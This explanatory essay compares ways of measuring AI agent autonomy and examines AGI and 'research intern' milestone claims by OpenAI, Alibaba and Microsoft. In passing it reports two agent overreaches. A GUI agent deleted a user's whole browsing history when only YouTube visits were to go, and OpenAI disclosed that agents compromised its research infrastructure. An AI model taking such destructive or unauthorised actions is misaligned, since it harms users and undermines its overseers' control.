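Suppose an agent completes 62% of its tasks alone, 71% when a user can approve its actions and 84% when it can also consult the user. If *s*ₖ is its success rate with the help typical of level *k*, its level is the highest *k* for which *s*ₖ ≥ *T*:

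| Pass mark (*T*) | The agent's level |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5: Observer |
| 70% | 4: Approver |
| 80% | 3: Consultant |
| 90% | 2 or 1, or no level if it never reaches 90% |

The agent behaves identically in every row, so whoever sets the pass mark largely decides the level. A lower pass mark makes an agent look more autonomous. A developer who wants to advertise a level 5 agent would prefer 60%, while one who wants an autonomy certificate, which promises that an agent stays at or below some level, would prefer 80%.

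Confirming a result close to the pass mark also takes many tasks. If an agent succeeds on 62 of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the tester couldn't tell whether its true success rate was above the 60% pass mark. Being reasonably sure would take about 1,600 tasks.

A bigger problem is that the test result depends heavily on the agent's capability. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, and they want to measure the help an agent requests, but their procedure measures the minimum help it *needs* to succeed.

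Suppose the developer gives this agent a better model and changes nothing else. The agent still asks its user as many questions as before, but when nobody answers, it makes a sensible guess and carries on, so it now completes 85% of the tasks alone. With a pass mark of 80%, it moves from level 3 to level 5, although its design is the same. An ordinary capability benchmark would have recorded the same improvement.

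The test does reflect the agent's design if the software forces the agent to wait. Suppose the developer blocks every change until a user approves it. The first round has no user, so the agent finishes nothing and scores 0%, however good its model is. With approvals it scores 85%, which correctly places it at level 4.

Assisted evaluation therefore measures an agent's design if the agent can't continue without its user, and mostly its capability if it can. Testers could separate the two by reporting how many times the agent asks for help when help is available, which the user's log already records, and how many more tasks it completes as a result. An agent that asks on nine tasks out of ten and gains only a few percentage points from the answers is capable but designed to consult. If an agent never asks and fails half its tasks, it is autonomous but performs poorly.

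The second agent shows that the procedure can also fail at the bottom of the scale. If an agent can't receive advice, more help can't raise its score, so it may never reach *T*. The test would then assign it no level, even though it is at level 5 by design.

The user's skill also affects the result. An experienced programmer may raise an agent's score from 62% to 84%, while a beginner raises it only to 70%. At level 1 the user does all the planning, so a high score partly reflects the user's skill. Using an AI to play the user would be cheaper and more consistent, but it wouldn't reproduce a person's boredom after fifty approval requests.

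### Reading the code instead

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) inspect an agent's orchestration code, the ordinary software that connects a model to its tools and its user, without running the agent. They score the code for impact (what the agent could affect) and oversight (how far people can supervise it). They tried the method on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building agents.

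Code inspection fits the idea of autonomy as a design decision more closely, because a better model doesn't change the score if the surrounding code stays the same. It is also safer, because an assessor can find out that an agent can delete a database without running the agent. Feng and colleagues accept that code inspection saves money and reduces risk, but consider it only a preliminary check because it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact.

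For example, a reader of the code for the shop's coding agent could find the line that stops every merge until a programmer clicks a button, and could be sure that the rule applies to all tickets. But if the agent's written instructions also include "ask when the ticket is unclear", the reader can't tell from the code whether it will ask once a day or on every ticket. That depends on the model, so the shop has to run the agent to find out.

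### OS-MAP's levels of tasks

The most direct attempt to turn a ladder of autonomy into a benchmark is by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OS-MAP*. It tests agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. The levels take their inspiration from SAE's driving levels, and each describes how the user and the agent divide the work:

- Level 1, reactive executor: the user specifies each action and the agent carries it out.
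- Level 2, deterministic planner: the user sets a simple goal and the agent plans the steps, as long as nothing unexpected happens.
- Level 3, adaptive agent: the agent copes with surprises, such as a pop-up window.
- Level 4, global conductor: the agent breaks up a large goal and works across several applications.
- Level 5, proactive companion: the agent notices what the user needs and starts without a request.

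The other axis of the grid is scope. An agent has narrow scope (S1) if it handles one scenario, such as managing a calendar. An S2 agent handles several scenarios in one domain, such as office work, and an S3 agent handles several scenarios in most or all of six domains. Like DeepMind's levels, the S3 definition leaves "most" undefined.

OS-MAP has 416 tasks in 15 applications. A program checks the state of the computer at the end and records a pass or a fail, with no credit for partial work. These are some of the results:

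| | Level 1 (25 tasks) | Level 2 (234) | Level 3 (115) | Level 4 (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| GUI-Actor-7B, with GPT-4o planning | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date, but the failures show what the levels test. At level 2, one agent deleted a user's entire browsing history when asked to delete only the YouTube visits. At level 4, another started filling in a form before reading the email with the information it needed.

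The overall scores depend on the mix of tasks. GUI-Actor scores just above UI-TARS overall because more than half of the tasks are at level 2, where GUI-Actor does slightly better. If all four levels counted equally, UI-TARS would lead by 15.8% to 14.2%. The samples at levels 1 and 4 are also small. UI-TARS's lead at level 1 amounts to two tasks, and Gemini's 2.4% at level 4 comes from a single success.

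People's scores also fall at every step, from 96% to under 60%. A person doesn't become less autonomous when a job involves three applications, so the levels must largely reflect how hard the tasks are. Chen and colleagues in effect equate autonomy with task difficulty, since they describe performance as how far an agent can work without human intervention, as shown by the complexity of the tasks it completes. A buyer can therefore use OS-MAP's results to judge how difficult a job an agent can manage alone, but not whether a particular product will ask before it sends an email.

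OS-MAP has no pass mark for its levels, so it's unclear whether UI-TARS, which succeeds on 48% of level 1 tasks, has reached level 1. Level 5 has no tasks, and it would be difficult to write any, because a normal test starts with an instruction and a proactive agent is supposed to act without one.

The benchmark gives agents a special action that hands control to a simulated supervisor, for instance at a login screen. Testers could measure autonomy in the sense of user involvement by counting how often each agent uses this action on tasks of equal difficulty.

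### How long a task can an agent finish?

The AI evaluator METR measures autonomy on a continuous scale rather than in levels. As Presgraves explains, a model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete by itself at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish in ten minutes.

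In March 2025, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later models have had far longer horizons.

People usually quote the 50% horizon, but few employers would accept work that fails half the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that AI tests miss, uses METR's data to compare the 50% and 80% horizons. For models since GPT-4, the 80% horizon is on average 0.19 times as long as the 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model that can do ten-hour tasks half the time can do tasks of just under two hours 80% of the time.

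The paper describes this drop with a curve that engineers use for the failure of machine parts. If *t*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*t*₅₀)^*k*)

The exponent *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It would be 1 if an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work. A value below 1 means the risk per minute declines as the work goes on, perhaps because a model or person that has got through the first hour understands the task and can fix mistakes. *Cognitive Dark Matter* estimates *k* at about 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people.

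In METR's data, people complete about half of 90-minute tasks and about 20% of 16-hour tasks. By the formula, a typical model with the same 90-minute horizon would complete only 3% of the 16-hour tasks. The 3% is a rough figure because it extrapolates far along one average curve. Still, two workers with the same 50% horizon can perform very differently on long projects, so a single horizon isn't enough to tell whether an AI can replace a person for a week.

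Time horizons have some advantages over levels. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but level numbers can't be compared this way. Time horizons also don't require anyone to decide where one level ends and the next begins. They could supply the missing test for OpenAI's level 3, at least if that level means several days of human work, as Altman reads it. OpenAI would only need to choose a success rate and a number of hours, though it might be able to claim the level much earlier at a 50% success rate than at 80%.

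METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a program can usually check the answer, so a long time horizon on them may not carry over to work such as negotiating with a supplier. Tasks that take several days are also expensive to build, because human experts have to do them first. A model that passes nearly all the tasks can't be scored precisely.

The measure also covers only work the model does unaided. Sumner kept correcting the agents' process during his port of Bun, so the port can't count as a year-long time horizon. The measure is also of capability, not how much freedom a developer gives the model.

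### Would two raters agree?

Many levels will still depend at least partly on judgement, and a level that varies with who assigns it is of little use to a regulator. Someone still has to match the log from an assisted evaluation to a description. *A Definition of AGI* leaves the grading to whoever runs the tasks and expects that different people may arrive at different scores.

There is little evidence on whether different raters would agree. Feng and colleagues report no comparison between raters for the five user roles. Presgraves rated all six systems alone and describes the agreement between raters as unknown. Presgraves's procedure would make a second rater's results easy to compare, because each rater has to quote the test that the system passed, record the evidence and explain why the system didn't reach the next level. The files are public, and Presgraves invites other people, including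 critics, to re-score the systems.

Ratings on that scale can also change without any change in the product. When Presgraves split each score into one for active use and one for idle time, several active scores changed on the same evidence, because features that run on a schedule now counted towards the idle score.

A proper study would have two or more people rate the same agents separately. The simplest result is the share of agents on which they agree, but some agreement happens by chance, especially if both raters put most agents in the middle. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

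κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters place 50 agents on a five-level scale and agree on 30 of them, or 60%. Each puts 10% of the agents at level 1, 20% at level 2, 40% at level 3, 20% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. Two people assigning levels at random in those proportions would agree 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 26% of the time. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.46, so the raters achieved slightly less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

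The size of the disagreements matters too. A company could use the scale as a rough guide if the raters never differed by more than one level, but the level descriptions would need rewriting if the raters split between level 2 and level 5. A study could also give the raters only the product's documents, then let them use the product, and see which ratings change. The AI Agent Index would be a good place to start, since its 30 agents already have published levels.

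## Company roadmaps as public messages and milestone claims

When an AI company announces that it has reached a milestone, the company is usually the only rater, so agreement between raters can't be studied. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a good recent example because the company announced the goal in advance and later published a good deal of evidence.

### An intern by September

Sam Altman set the goal on a livestream in October 2025. He said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

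On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI that does clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction. Some of those jobs must be large enough to occupy a skilled researcher for a few days.

The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may need. An agent that finished one three-day task in ten, and only because a researcher corrected it every hour, would arguably qualify, but few people would call it an intern.

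The wording of the goal also changed. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described it in March 2026 as an "autonomous AI research intern". The tasks were still supposed to take a person a few days, but by September the intern worked "under human direction". This looks like a lower bar, although Altman's original phrase was "research assistant", and assistants usually take direction. None of the three wordings set a success rate or a limit on human help, so OpenAI had a lot of room to decide what counted as meeting the goal.

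### What the figures measure

Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours, for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

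eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure can also rise when agents perform poorly, since an agent that takes twice as long on the same job adds twice as many hours.

The agents' success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of researchers' requests and to estimate how long a person would have needed for each. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easier and harder tasks. But a human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

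Those hours are estimates of how long a person would take, not how long the agents ran, so the longest of these tasks is about one day's work. The intern is supposed to handle some tasks of a few days. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the agents probably needed help at least as often on longer tasks. The analysis also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may include much of the open-ended work that makes research difficult.

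Daily work at OpenAI also provides some evidence. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of its main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. This suggests agents are useful for troubleshooting, a well-defined task but a small part of research.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

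*Cognitive Dark Matter* fitted a curve to METR's tasks. By a rough calculation from that curve, an agent that finishes 46% of three-hour tasks alone would finish only about 4% of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. OpenAI's tasks may follow a different curve, and its definition doesn't require the intern to work alone. The claim therefore seems fair if "intern" means a system that can do some multi-day tasks with plenty of supervision, but it would be misleading if readers took it to mean a system that can be left to finish such tasks unsupervised.

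### OpenAI marks its own work

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. The article accepts that the figures are probably accurate, but complains that nobody outside the company can check them.

It suggests watching whether OpenAI releases better models faster than before. Outsiders can observe this, unlike internal figures, but it wouldn't isolate the intern's contribution. OpenAI's computing power has also grown significantly since 2025, so its models might have improved faster even without agents.

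An outside check wouldn't require OpenAI to publish its research secrets. An independent evaluator could take a random sample of the tasks, look at the records and decide which ones the agents had finished. It could also separate small clarifications from cases where a researcher rescued the project.

### From five levels to three waves

The intern wasn't on OpenAI's 2024 list of five levels. The company's public description of the path ahead has changed several times since then:

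| Date | Stages | What marks the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Chatbots, Reasoners, Agents, Innovators, Organizations | A new ability or kind of work |
| October 2025 | Research intern, then AI researcher | A job title and a target date |
| July 2026 | Chatbots, coding agents, persistent agents | A new kind of product |
| November 2026 | Limits on superintelligence, not yet specified | Proof of adequate safeguards |

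In the July 2026 version, Altman describes AI as arriving in three waves: chatbots, coding agents and "persistent agents". Only chatbots also had their own level in the 2024 list. Coding agents had no separate level then, and Reasoners, Innovators and Organizations are no longer stages. Persistent agents are closest to the old level 3, which Bloomberg had described as systems that work for several days.

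Waves also avoid the questions a company invites when it claims level 4 and may not have finished level 3, because a new wave can begin while the previous one is still growing. This fits what happened better than a strict ladder, since people kept using chatbots after coding agents arrived. But it gives outsiders less to test, because a wave has no threshold that a company must meet.

The main term for the companies' goal has been changing too. When OpenAI announced the intern, Willison remarked that "RSI" seemed to be the company's new "AGI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. It's somewhat more specific than AGI, but it has the same problem of covering very different degrees of capability, from fixing one bug in a training program to designing the next model without help.

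OpenAI had good reasons to revise its stages, since by 2026 it knew far more about which abilities would arrive first. But it didn't publish a way to convert each old list to the new one, so an investor who wrote down "level 2" in September 2024 can't use the three waves to work out how much progress OpenAI has made since.

### Limits without steps

In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). This proposal sounds more like a scale. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

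The proposal doesn't define any steps. It says only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

They do suggest a measure, perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th piece of a text with *N* pieces, its perplexity is:

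*PP* = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ]

A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5, which is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

Laboratories could use perplexity to draw a precise line if they all used the same text and tokenized it the same way. But they would need another test to decide where the line should go, because perplexity doesn't measure whether people can monitor a model. It doesn't measure autonomy either, since two companies could run models with the same score, one in a sealed test environment and the other with access to a bank account.

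### Alibaba's three stages

Other companies also present their plans as stages. At Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence. In the first, AI learns from people and acquires general reasoning abilities. In the second, it uses tools and acts in the real world to assist people. In the third, it improves itself and surpasses people. Wu placed current AI in the second stage.

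Alibaba's list and OpenAI's 2024 levels both move from understanding to action, but OpenAI's top level is running an organization, while Alibaba's is self-improvement. An AI that improves itself but can't run a company might therefore be at the top of Alibaba's list and well short of the top of OpenAI's. Wu described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal, whereas OpenAI introduced its levels as a way to track progress towards AGI.

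Neither company supplied a test for moving between stages. Wu said that self-improvement would depend on AI having access to raw data from the physical world and learning by itself, but these conditions don't set a threshold for reaching a stage. For example, a warehouse robot that adjusts its grip after dropping a box meets both to a small degree.

The speech also had a commercial purpose. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, and Wu said it would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had already planned to invest in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. A roadmap that ends in superintelligence helps Alibaba explain to shareholders why so much computing power would be needed. The roadmap could still be right, but investors may care more about where the stages lead than about how to distinguish them.

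### Paying by the definition

For several years, the label "AGI" also directly affected payments and legal rights. According to Willison's history of the agreement, OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, so both companies had a financial interest in how AGI was defined.

| Period | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
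|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI would declare it, and an expert panel would verify it | Exclusive rights, access to research methods and revenue payments |
| Since April 2026 | No decision needed for the published licence and payment terms | Neither the licence nor the payments |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This test would be hard to apply in a contract because it doesn't say which jobs to count or how well a system must do them. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial threshold. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system must both outperform people and generate returns of about $100 billion or more for early investors.

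Willison quotes slightly different wording, which required systems with "the ability to generate" these profits, so OpenAI might not have needed to earn the money first. Somebody would then have had to judge whether a system *could* earn $100 billion, which depends on prices, competitors and customers as well as the AI. At the time, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029.

A profit threshold is easier to measure than intelligence, at least once the profit has been made. But if OpenAI had built a system that outperformed people at nearly every job and given it away, the system might have failed the financial part of the test.

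Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. Microsoft had by then invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, so it had a lot to lose from a premature announcement.

The October 2025 agreement added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032, even if AGI arrived sooner.

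*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft at 20%, or $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to want an early verdict from the panel and Microsoft a reason to want a late one. An outside panel was a sensible response, although the companies didn't name its members or publish the test they would apply in their announcement.

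The panel soon lost its part in these terms. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies didn't say why they made the change or whether the panel still has any role.

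Brockman's welcoming reporters to the "AGI era" that September therefore had no effect on the published payment terms, although a formal declaration of AGI a year earlier could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

### Five criteria for an AGI claim

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a way to examine such claims before debating whether they are true. It starts from the premise that people can agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

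The claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a "well-educated adult" at many tasks depends on which tasks count. An AI may well pass if the person making the claim can choose the tasks, but the models tested in 2025 fail if they have to match the adult across all ten domains in *A Definition of AGI*, because they scored zero on storing new memories.

Aguilera Briones rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. The table gives the published ratings for DeepMind's levels. The last column applies the same rules to OpenAI's intern definition, which Aguilera Briones did not rate.

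| Criterion | Question | DeepMind's levels | OpenAI's intern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could independent testers run the test and agree on the result? | Partial: they describe a future benchmark but don't supply one | Partial: a system could fail, but there is no pass mark |
| Generality | Does the definition require a broad range of abilities, fixed in advance? | High: generality has its own axis | Low: research tasks that OpenAI selects are enough |
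| Explicitness on autonomy | Is it clear whether the system must act alone? | High: autonomy has a separate scale | Partial: a person directs the work, but the amount of help is open |
| Reference standard | Is it clear who or what the system must match? | Partial: the percentiles need more detail | Partial: "skilled researcher" and "a few days" are both loose |
| Procedural stability | Will the rule mean the same thing later? | Partial: the versions are public, but there is no set procedure for revisions | Low: the wording changed without a published record of how the test had changed |

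The low rating for generality is a minor criticism, because an AI research intern doesn't need to know law or medicine. The low rating for stability is more serious. OpenAI could answer that every version described roughly the same kind of assistant, which might justify a "partial". But it would still need to show that it hadn't relaxed the test after learning how its agents performed.

The sixth part of the framework is an audit of who controls the definition, covering who wrote it, who benefits from the result, who certifies success, who outside can check or appeal, and who may change the rules. For the intern milestone, OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to benefit, certified the result and could change the wording, and outsiders had no way to appeal. DeepMind's levels do only a little better, since the laboratory wrote them and its researchers rated its own models, with no outside body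 to verify the ratings.

Aguilera Briones stresses that a claim isn't false just because whoever makes it has a stake in the result. The audit only shows why an outsider may want independent evidence. It gives no score, and the framework never combines the five ratings into one, so it can't be used to determine whether OpenAI has built an intern. Applying the framework to the September claim would show what OpenAI still needs to specify before outsiders can judge it: the tasks, the success rate, the permitted help and who certifies the result.

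The framework itself needs testing. Aguilera Briones alone devised the criteria, chose the definitions and rated them, and acknowledges that other raters might reach different results. Several boundaries are debatable, such as how much a definition can change before its stability falls from partial to low. Still, it is easier to see where people disagree about written rules than about a slogan.

### Publicity and public information

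OpenAI says it published its September report because people can't govern AGI democratically unless they understand how the most capable systems are developing inside laboratories. It also wants to encourage other companies to disclose similar information and to help the field agree on common measurements. It thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

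OpenAI could also have wanted publicity. A company that meets a deadline looks competent to investors and potential hires, and "automated research intern" makes a better headline than "agents succeed more often at one-day tasks". The date of the announcement also drew attention to the part of the record that OpenAI had chosen to call a success.

But the report included details that an advertisement would have left out, including how often people had to intervene and that agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July. OpenAI had responded by shutting down a service used in training and pausing some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks.

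Some of the most useful figures concern computing power rather than the intern. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. A government considering limits on one dangerous model could learn from this that the company may use the computers to train others instead.

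*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published an essay that weekend calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such warnings can make a company's products seem more powerful. They also give the public a reason to demand better evidence and to ask what the company itself will do if the risks grow.

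On balance, the report served the public better than silence would have, mainly because of the figures and incidents it disclosed. The milestone announcement that OpenAI had built an "intern" adds little for readers who already know how often agents finish a day's work and how often people help them. Readers who see only the headline will probably think the agents are more independent than the evidence supports.

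Public milestones could be much more informative if companies fixed the test in advance. OpenAI could still do this for the automated AI researcher it hopes to have by March 2028. It could publish now the kinds of tasks, the required success rate and the maximum human help allowed, and let an outside evaluator choose the actual tasks later. If OpenAI then changed the definition, people could see what had changed and whether the new test was easier.
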